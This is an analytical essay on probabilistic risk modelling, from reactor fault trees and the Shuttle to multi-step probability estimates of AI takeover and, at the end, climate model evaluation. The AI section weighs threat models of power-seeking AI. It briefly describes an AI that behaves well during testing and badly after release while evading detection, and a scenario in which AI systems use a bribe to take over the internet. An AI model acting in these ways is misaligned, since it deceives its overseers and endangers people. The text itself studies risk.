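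Every probability in an event tree is conditional on what has already happened. If an earthquake burst the pipe, it may also have damaged the pumps, and 11 in 10,000 would then be much too low.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first large-scale use of these trees. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began the study, and the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed it. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They took their methods from the Defense Department and NASA.

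Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are still decaying. Rasmussen's team therefore looked for ways a plant could lose the ability to remove that heat. Some accident sequences began with a loss of cooling water through a break or leak, and others with a "transient", an event such as a power cut that forces the reactor to shut down. The team screened thousands of sequences and kept the ones that contributed most to the risk. They used failure records from reactors where they had them, borrowed records from other industries where they didn't, and filled the remaining gaps with engineers' judgement. To estimate the harm to the public, they ran 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population through a computer.

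The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. American commercial reactors of the types it covered had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record was weak evidence by itself, because reactors that melted once in 67 reactor-years would still have a 5% chance of running that long without a melt. The study's reassurance therefore came almost entirely from its fault trees and event trees.

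In the executive summary, the team wrote that accidents at 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was, roughly once in a million years. This counted only deaths soon after the accident. A later table lists 170 extra cancers a year, over a few decades, for an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, such an accident would happen about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often as the meteorite strike.

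The team conceded that they could not prove they had considered every accident, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would substantially change the overall risk.

### What the Lewis review found

After two years of attacks on the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both earlier critics and defenders. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but not of the confidence Rasmussen's team had in its results. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty by giving it as a factor of five. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that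 there was no way to measure whether they were.

The worst example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod failed about 1 time in 10,000, so three independent failures would coincide once in a trillion. The team also tried a model in which 1 rod failure in 100 has a cause that stops all the rods, and got one in a million. They then took the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurd because it assumed that rods never fail from a common cause, and there was no reason to think the true value lay halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average would have given one in two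 million, which is 500 times higher.

A common-cause failure occurred at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, seven months before Rasmussen's team published its final report. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to some insulation, and the fire burned through cables that served several safety systems. The builders had run some of these cables closer together than the rules allowed. The staff improvised and saved the reactor. The study did not present fire as an important way for an accident to start.

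Rasmussen's team did analyse Browns Ferry in an appendix, but they made a different kind of mistake by treating the time at which relief valves failed as random. The reactor had eleven of these valves, which kept its pressure low enough for the staff to pump in water easily. Seven failed early in the fire and the other four after five and a half hours. The team calculated a 63% chance that the last four would have failed sooner than they did, but the valves had stopped because the tank that powered them ran out of air. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

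The team had also analysed only one reactor of each of the two main American types and applied the results to 98 others. Many of those 98 lacked an automatic pump shut-off, which made a meltdown from one kind of accident ten times less likely in one of the reactors the team had analysed.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the missing accidents mattered. They wrote that no tree can be complete, so what matters is whether the omissions are small. Some thought that unknown accidents would multiply the risk by a small number at most, since none had turned up in several hundred reactor-years. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown routes to a melt and be confident that the total was far below the limit set by experience. Ord and colleagues later made much the same point in their formula that allows for a flawed argument. If a tree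 gives one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and there is a 5% chance that it omits something that causes one in 1,000 reactor-years, allowing for that chance doubles the estimate.

The nuclear industry's researchers thought Lewis had been too critical of the study's central estimates. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work for the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, estimated that the study's results were most likely too high by a factor of 12. But it agreed with Lewis that the error bars were too small, and estimated the factor at 13.

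In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary. In a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE, it said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut down as designed and three backup pumps started, but no water got through because somebody had left a valve shut in each of the two lines. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators concluded from their instruments that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held almost all of the radioactivity, and nobody died in the accident.

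The accident began with a transient, continued with a small leak and became severe through human error. Rasmussen's team had identified all three as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving these three enough attention in its research or regulation. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the NRC's blog, describes the team's study as "rescued by a major reactor accident".

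There had also been a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. Trees help people recognise such events as warnings. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, then for every full accident there should be about a hundred occasions when only the first two happen. Regulators can count those occasions and raise the estimated probability of an accident if there are more than expected.

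The accident at Three Mile Island was better evidence for the team's fault trees and event trees than for its estimate of the overall rate of core melts. American commercial reactors had run for some 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident. At the estimated rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was 2%, and at the top of the team's range it was about 10%. One accident isn't enough to establish a rate, but this one made it harder to believe that the estimate was too high.

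### The record since

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so if the central estimate applied to all of them, about one core should have melted. Five cores melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The observed rate therefore depends on whether one counts cores or accidents.

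| Counting rule | Core melts | Reactor-years (approximate) | Observed rate | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |
| World, counting accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| World, counting reactors | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |

A looser definition would add several early gas-cooled and experimental reactors in which a small part of the fuel melted.

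All three rates are higher than the central estimate but within the factor of five, though the last row is only just within it. If one accident were expected, three or more would still happen by chance about 8% of the time. The estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but it was far less wrong than its harshest critics feared.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Rasmussen's team, who had studied two American designs. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type with very different physics, and its operators had switched off safety systems for a test. The team had warned against applying their figure to the year 2000 because they expected later plants to be safer. Many plants did change after Three Mile Island. The 20,000 reactor-years therefore come from reactors with quite different risks.

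Fukushima is harder to excuse because its reactors were similar to the boiling-water reactor in the study, although the study assumed American sites. An earthquake cut the power lines to the plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded generators and switchgear. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators could still supply power. If each had failed independently 1 time in 100, losing twelve would have been almost impossible. Lewis and colleagues had included "floods, tsunamis" in their list of eight kinds of event that could start a common-cause failure.

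### The Space Shuttle

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. He wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, the kind of figure working engineers gave, to 1 in 100,000, which came from managers. At 1 in 100,000, he observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

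Feynman compared this with the record of solid-fuel rockets, which the shuttle used as boosters. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. A safety officer thought that modern designs and great care might lower the rate to about 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a vehicle with people on board was bound to be much more reliable. Their new reference class, crewed vehicles built with special care, included far too few flights to support a figure like 1 in 100,000.

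NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, or about 1 in every 68 flights. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights would be 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and about one in a million under the managers' estimate.

Challenger broke up because hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its boosters. The joint had two rubber seals, the second as a backup for the first, but cold stiffens rubber and the morning was cold, so both were weak at the same time. NASA later used fault and event trees, drawing on experience from the whole programme, to reassess the early flights. Its analysts put the risk on the first flight at roughly 1 in 10, so even the engineers Feynman spoke to may have been too optimistic about the shuttle as it was then.

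### Whether readers notice a missing branch

A fault tree can look complete when it is missing branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice the omissions. They showed participants a tree for "a car fails to start" and asked them to estimate the share of failures that belonged to each branch. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw it put about 8% of failures in the last branch.

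A second group saw the tree without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches 39%, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but it put 14% there. A third group, whose tree left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, should have put 61% under "all other problems" but put 23%. Both groups gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could see.

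Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, and telling people to think about what was missing only partly helped. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when it was split into two branches. An analyst could therefore make a danger look larger or smaller just by changing how the tree divides its causes.

This is better evidence about people who read trees than about people who draw them. Most of the participants were making quick estimates, while Rasmussen's team spent three years on their trees and could draw on two decades of work on reactor accidents. But policymakers are usually in the participants' position. They see a finished diagram, and their feeling that it covers everything is weak evidence that it does.

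### What the trees need

Engineers can trust the total from a tree when they know the system's parts, know how each can fail, and have counted how often it does. A cooling pump meets these conditions well, but an operator in an emergency meets them only partly, because he may make things worse in ways nobody listed, or save the plant, as the staff did at Browns Ferry. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider the method a poor fit for AI unless analysts adapt it substantially, because it assumes they can specify most failures in advance.

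Where data are thin, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to give upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure, and to use the tree to find out which failures lead to which accidents. Rasmussen's team had already shown that tracing failures this way was useful. In the pressurised-water reactor they studied, the largest part of the meltdown risk came from a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow only one way. By the time of the Lewis review, the reactors with that problem had new safeguards against it, even though nobody could say whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right.

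## Multiplying the steps of an argument for AI takeover

A forecaster can use the arithmetic of an event tree to estimate the probability of an AI takeover, even though most of the events that would lead to one have no failure records like those for a reactor's pumps and valves. She writes the warning as a series of steps, judges how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities.

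The arithmetic is exact for any number of steps, but the probabilities are hard to judge. People who apply the method to AI get answers that differ by a factor of more than three million.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known attempt, while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each of his six premises concerns the period before 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

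1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to release: 40%.
4. Some of the released systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
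6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be: 95%.

The running product falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%. The largest proportional drops come at premises 3 and 5. Carlsmith thought testing would expose many dangerous systems before anyone released them. He also thought $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was far short of the end of human control.

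He was unsure of these numbers. His overall estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Doubling the probability of one premise doubles the product, so moving premise 3 from 40% to 80% would raise the result from 5% to 10%. Raising any single premise to certainty gives at most 13%, whereas lowering any one to 1% gives less than 0.2%. A sceptic therefore needs only one weak step, while a pessimist has to defend high probabilities for several. Small changes in the same direction also compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%.

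A forecaster can also update the chain as events unfold. A reader in 2026 who believes the first two premises have already come true should set both to 100%, which gives 9.9% with Carlsmith's other numbers.

### What other people gave for the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to review the report, among them the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and a software engineer who stayed anonymous. It later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the same questions to superforecasters, who are people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith published their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

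| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Wallace | Engineer | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 30% | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 15% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 95% | 10% | 30% |
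| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 30% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% | none given | 70% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.00002% |
| Own overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Garfinkel never differ by more than a factor of five on any one premise. But they differ moderately on almost every premise, always in the same direction, so the products of their estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

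Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, but for opposite reasons, which their overall figures alone would not show. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 but thought such systems would very probably do great damage if somebody did. The engineer expected the systems to be built but thought people would catch the problems early. If a company built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would hardly change.

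The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology. They gave the first three premises together a 42% chance, twice his figure. But they thought it far less likely that the trouble would grow into a catastrophe, and their numbers for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. The biggest gap is at premise 5, so that is the place to look for a crux, a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing people's estimates closer together. Carlsmith and the superforecasters mostly need to settle whether people would regain control after a very expensive accident.

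Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree about premise 6. The superforecasters gave it a 40% probability, but Carlsmith regards it as largely an ethical question. Someone might think that a future run by machines could be good, and being skilled at forecasting elections would not make that view correct.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust the superforecasters on questions about the distant future, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his.

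The superforecasters' answers also depended on how they were asked. Their medians for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked directly for the overall probability. On separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can) by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it came by then, it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%. The later deadline may explain part of the difference, but it is hard to see why they thought APS systems twice as likely by 2070 as general intelligence.

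### Whether long chains understate the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, argues that chains like Carlsmith's tend to give probabilities that are too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump less than a 2% chance of winning the nomination, but he won it.

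There is good reason to suspect that the estimate was bad, even though one surprising result doesn't show it. A candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he can withstand scandals and hostile party leaders, so his chances at the later stages should be well above 50%. Forecasters who write down a probability for each stage often fail to imagine how much they would have learned by then.

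Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent can produce a large error. Suppose governments and AI companies are equally likely to be careless or careful, and a disaster takes four steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if they are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful. A forecaster who considers each step separately will give it 50%, and multiplying the four gives 6%. The right answer is 33%, because the disaster would happen about 66% of the time if they are careless and almost never if they are careful. She could also get 33% by multiplying, but she would have to estimate each step's probability given that the earlier steps had happened. Those probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, since each step that happens is evidence of carelessness.

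The method is therefore sound, but it is still unclear whether Carlsmith used the right numbers. He did allow for what earlier steps would reveal, writing that very costly failures become much more likely once premises 2 and 3 are true. Yet his probability falls back to 40% at premise 5, where Kokotajlo, who has little faith in how civilisation would respond, gives 95%.

If people who use chains fail to update enough, their direct estimates should be higher than their products. The table has two such cases, the superforecasters (1% against 0.2%) and Kokotajlo (65% against 44%), but neither is strong evidence. The superforecasters' median answers to the six questions may come from six different people, so the product may not match anyone's opinion. Kokotajlo's overall figure may include disasters that don't fit the premises.

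Carlsmith did his own test by condensing the argument into three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his answers consistent, so the test was unlikely to reveal a problem.

Yudkowsky also objects that people dislike giving extreme probabilities. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* imagined adding ten irrelevant conditions that almost certainly hold, such as that the vacuum of space has not collapsed. A forecaster who gives each of them 99% will cut her estimate by about a tenth for no reason. This is a fair warning about long lists of near-certainties, but Carlsmith's product is low mainly because of two premises at 40%, and reluctance to say 99% doesn't explain those estimates.

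Critics who think the probability is much higher therefore have to argue about AI itself, as Soares did in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He put the three condensed premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought even this was probably too low. Much of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether dangerous abilities would arrive gradually. Carlsmith expected warnings from lesser failures, which people would notice and correct. Soares replied that an AI that could get 90% of the way through designing a lethal nanomachine would not have 90% of the effect, so there might be little sign of danger until an AI could finish the design.

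Carlsmith answered that aeroplanes had also crossed a sharp line between not flying and flying, yet the first ones flew only a few hundred feet. He was more impressed by Soares's remark that 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers would let him do things that a million hours from six-year-olds would not. Soares also said he would give humanity much better odds if general intelligence arrived after 2070. None of this has much to do with the number of steps in the argument.

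Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is that a chain leaves out other routes to the same disaster, and Carlsmith agrees. The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares would add more, including for surprises he could not name. People who saw a fault tree with missing branches gave too little probability to "all other problems", so Carlsmith's allowance could easily be too small.

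### Conditions hidden inside a step

A chain can also overstate the risk if a step contains a condition that the forecaster has overlooked. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the argument for AI takeover depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would all want certain things, such as power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. He examines the leading defences and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough for the argument.

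A weak version of instrumental convergence is easy to accept. Money helps with most plans, and most people want some. But few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over a country. For premise 5 to hold, an AI system has to want enough power to disempower everybody, and to prefer taking it to the many ways of getting by with less. Carlsmith discusses instrumental convergence at length in his report, but it is not one of the six premises, so a reader could assign a probability to every premise without assigning one to this claim.

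*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's premises into finer claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This matters because a dangerous system could look attractive by behaving well during testing, then behave badly afterwards. It would have to know when testing is over, care about what happens after its release, and avoid detection. If each of these has a 70% chance, the chance of all three is 34%, and if each has an 80% chance, it is 51%.

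Multiplying Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 by either figure would be a mistake, because he may already have allowed for these conditions and they apply only to deception. A company could also release a dangerous system because it overestimated its ability to control the system, or because a competitor was about to release something similar. A hidden condition lowers the estimate for a step only if the step can't happen without it and the forecaster forgot it.

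Instrumental convergence comes much closer to meeting this test, because without some version of it there is little reason to expect power-seeking. Thorstad's criticism therefore addresses a step that the argument needs. The probabilities he gave as a reviewer are harder to defend. He gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, which allows almost no chance that the thesis is true for reasons its defenders haven't found. If that chance were even 5%, and premise 3 would then deserve Carlsmith's 40%, it should get at least 2%, twenty times what he gave it.

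### Turning the chain around

Soares thinks that Carlsmith set up the problem backwards, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In his view, an organisation must have time to work out how to build a safe system, its rivals must not rush it, and governments must not get in the way. Each extra requirement lowers the chance of survival and so raises the estimate of doom.

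The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but they get the opposite arithmetic. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that lead it to leave us alone.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy us.

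Humanity has four ways to survive, and any one is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of doom is the chance that the scientific barriers fail, multiplied by the chance that a ban fails if there are no barriers, and so on. If each way has a 50% chance of success when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%. Adding a fifth way to survive, also at 50%, would halve it.

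If survival instead needed four things to go right, each with the same 50% chance, the probability of doom would be 93.75%. The answer changes because the failures combine differently. In fault-tree terms, Cappelen and colleagues join them with an AND gate, so doom requires all of them, while Soares uses an OR gate, so any one is enough. Anyone who reports a P(doom) from a list of safeguards should say whether survival requires only one of them to work or all of them.

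Real safeguards probably include some that are enough on their own and others that need several conditions to hold together. A worldwide ban would protect people even if nobody knew how to make AI safe, but a company trying to make its system safe needs both competent researchers and managers who will give them time.

In Cappelen and colleagues' examples, someone who gives each survival story a 10% chance gets a 66% probability of doom, and someone who gives each a 90% chance gets one in ten thousand. An "alignment fan", who has most faith in giving AI good goals, puts the four stories at 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% and gets 22%. They give a hesitant pessimist, whose figure for each story lies between 5% and 25%, a probability of doom of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316. The error doesn't affect their conclusions, but it is in one of the paper's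 easiest calculations.

"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. This conclusion relies on the paper's objections to each survival story. The arithmetic alone can't support it, because someone who has no idea and assigns 50% to every step would get 6.25% from the paper's four stories but 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises.

Cappelen and colleagues' method does change who has to defend the high numbers. A critic of Carlsmith can simply point to a doubtful premise, but a critic of Cappelen and colleagues has to say how humanity will survive and how sure he is. If he gives the first two stories together an 80% chance, then to keep the probability of doom below 5% he must be more than 75% confident that good goals or human oversight would protect us from extremely powerful AI. Svarc takes up part of this task in *Defending Alignment*, which argues for the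 story in which AI has good goals.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. Over thousands of years, a ban has to hold against every government and company that might break it, and oversight has to keep working as AI improves. Someone could therefore consistently accept both Carlsmith's 5% and a much higher figure from Cappelen and colleagues.

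### Averaging people who disagree

A decision-maker with a dozen different answers may want to combine them into one. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held an essay contest to test its views on AI risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates took survey answers for the steps of an argument like Carlsmith's and combined them into many simulated forecasts. The essay's headline figure for the risk of catastrophe was 1.6%. A critic objected that the ordinary average of the same forecasts was 9.65%.

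Both figures are averages. For estimates of 50% and 0.5%, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is about 25%. The geometric mean, which Rasmussen's team used for control rods, is 5%.

Suppose two boxes each hold 1,000 balls, with 500 black balls in one and 5 in the other. Someone tosses a coin to choose a box, and a player draws a ball from it. If 10,000 people play, about 2,525 of them will draw a black ball, so the arithmetic mean of the two boxes' probabilities gives the right odds for a bet. The arithmetic mean is the right average when each estimate would be correct in some possible world and we don't know which world we live in.

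Now suppose there is only one box, and two people who have glimpsed the inside put the chance of drawing black at 50% and 0.5%. At least one of them is badly wrong. The geometric mean of their guesses is 5%, ten times smaller than one and ten times larger than the other, which is a sensible compromise if people tend to be wrong by some factor in either direction. However, the same two people put the chance of *not* drawing black at 50% and 99.5%, and the geometric mean of those figures is about 71%. The two means add up to about 76%, when they should add up to 100%.

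Forecasters avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and converting the result back to a probability. For 50% and 0.5%, this gives 6.6%. Bates used this method too.

Very small estimates strongly affect the geometric mean of odds. Eleven of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave a usable overall estimate, counting Soares at 77%, and the other gave only an upper limit. The arithmetic mean of the eleven estimates is 18%, the median is 3.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 2.4%. Leaving out Thorstad's 0.00002% would triple the geometric mean to 7.4%, but would raise the arithmetic mean only to 20%. An equally confident pessimist, at 99.99998%, could pull the geometric mean up just as far as Thorstad pulls it down.

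Bates wrote that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That is a claim about possible worlds, as in the game with two boxes, and on that reading the essay should have used the arithmetic mean for betting odds. If the simulated forecasts are only opinions about one world, about 1.6% is a defensible summary of them, but their spread measures how much people disagree, not how many possible worlds are safe.

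A simulation can also introduce the multiple-stage fallacy before any results are averaged. If it combines one person's answer to the first step with someone else's answer to the second, it loses the connection between each person's answers. Suppose one person gives each of four steps a 90% probability and another gives each 10%. Their products are 66% and 0.01%, which average to 33%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average product of 6%.

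The essay's main point, that "means are misleading", is more defensible than the headline figure. In the game with two boxes, a player who can find out which box he has should do so before betting. Similarly, research that showed whether we face a 50% or a 0.5% risk would be very valuable, and we couldn't learn which we face from either average alone.

### What a list of routes adds

Carlsmith's premises describe one route to disaster, in which AI systems take power that nobody meant them to have. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists others. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at Toronto. Gowers recounts that Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety.

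They wrote the paper to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. They first ask whether anybody intended to kill. If so, they ask whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system. This makes five categories, and they offer a scenario for each:

- **No intention to kill.** Robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and come to outnumber human voters. Solar panels become more profitable than farmland, and people starve.
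- **States.** Countries program their drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and a small clash escalates into a world war.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies end up at war with governments, and one of them releases a lethal pathogen after vaccinating its own staff.
- **Individuals.** Terrorists rehearse an attack on humanity in a simulated world until the plan works.
- **AI systems.** An AI that runs a social media service obtains a more capable system through a bribe, and the two take over the internet. They later use the living world, people included, as raw material.

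Only the last of these clearly follows Carlsmith's chain. In the robot economy, people hand over power gradually, by law and often willingly. Unintended power-seeking might never cause a trillion dollars of damage, so premise 4 could be false even if everybody starved. A government that used Carlsmith's premises to decide what to watch for could miss this outcome. The wars and the terrorist attack fall outside his question because he excluded harm from people who misuse AI.

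The classification is complete by construction, since an event either involved an intention to kill or didn't. That is an advantage over a fault tree with missing branches, but completeness is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a tree with one branch for dead batteries and another for "everything else" is also complete. Critch and Tsimerman give only one scenario per category, and there may be more likely ones that nobody has written down. They also count only events in which people are killed, so their list leaves out a scenario where AI takes all power from humanity but leaves everyone alive, which would satisfy Carlsmith's premise 5.

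They don't give any probabilities. To estimate a total, someone could write a chain for each of the five categories and add the results, as long as she counted no scenario twice. If each category came to 1%, the total would be 5%, and a perfect defence against rogue AI would still leave 4%.

The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a version of the multiple-stage fallacy that comes from adding probabilities. A person who is reluctant to give any of five categories less than 5% will get a total of 25%. If she then splits "institutions" into companies, churches, universities and criminal gangs and gives each 5%, her total will rise to 40% even though she has learned nothing about AI.

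The scenarios also vary in how much they explain. A military analyst could check the mechanism in the drone war by asking how quickly automatic retaliation would spread and who could switch it off. The terrorist scenario explains in some detail how simulated violence becomes popular, but not how the plan then kills nearly everyone. Gary Marcus found that last step missing, and a critic like him would want it broken down into its own chain of steps.

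## Simulations of climate, ozone and resources against later events

Modellers use simulations to study how quickly a danger grows and whether one change speeds up another, which a chain of premises with a probability for each step can't show. They describe the system at one moment with a set of state variables and write equations for how those variables change from one moment to the next. The fixed numbers in the equations are the parameters. A scenario supplies whatever the modeller doesn't try to predict, such as how much coal people will burn.

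A very simple climate simulation has one state variable, T, the number of degrees by which the Earth's surface has warmed. Each year it changes like this:

change in T = (F − λT) ÷ C

F is the forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. λ is the extra energy the planet radiates to space for each degree of warming, and C is the energy needed to warm the surface by a degree. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of about 3.7. If λ is 1.2 and C is 10, the surface warms by 0.37°C in the first year and 0.33°C in the second, and it ends up 3.1°C warmer.

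If this forecast turns out too warm, people may have emitted less than the scenario assumed, the value of λ may be too low, or the equation may omit something important, such as the deep ocean, which absorbs heat for centuries. Critics could not distinguish between these explanations if the forecaster had announced only the 3.1°C.

### Fifty years of climate projections

Climate scientists have been publishing such models long enough to compare them with later events. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature from 1970 to 2001 with measurements up to 2017. They called a projection consistent with the measurements if the 95% range for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four had too much warming and three had too little.

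Climate modellers can't be expected to foresee economic growth or environmental law, so Hausfather and colleagues also tested the physics separately. They divided each model's warming by its rise in forcing and compared the result with the same ratio for the real world. Suppose a model projects 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 watts of forcing, and the world warms by 0.6°C from 1 watt. The forecast is 50% too warm, but the model and the world both warm by 0.6°C per watt, so the whole error comes from the scenario. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

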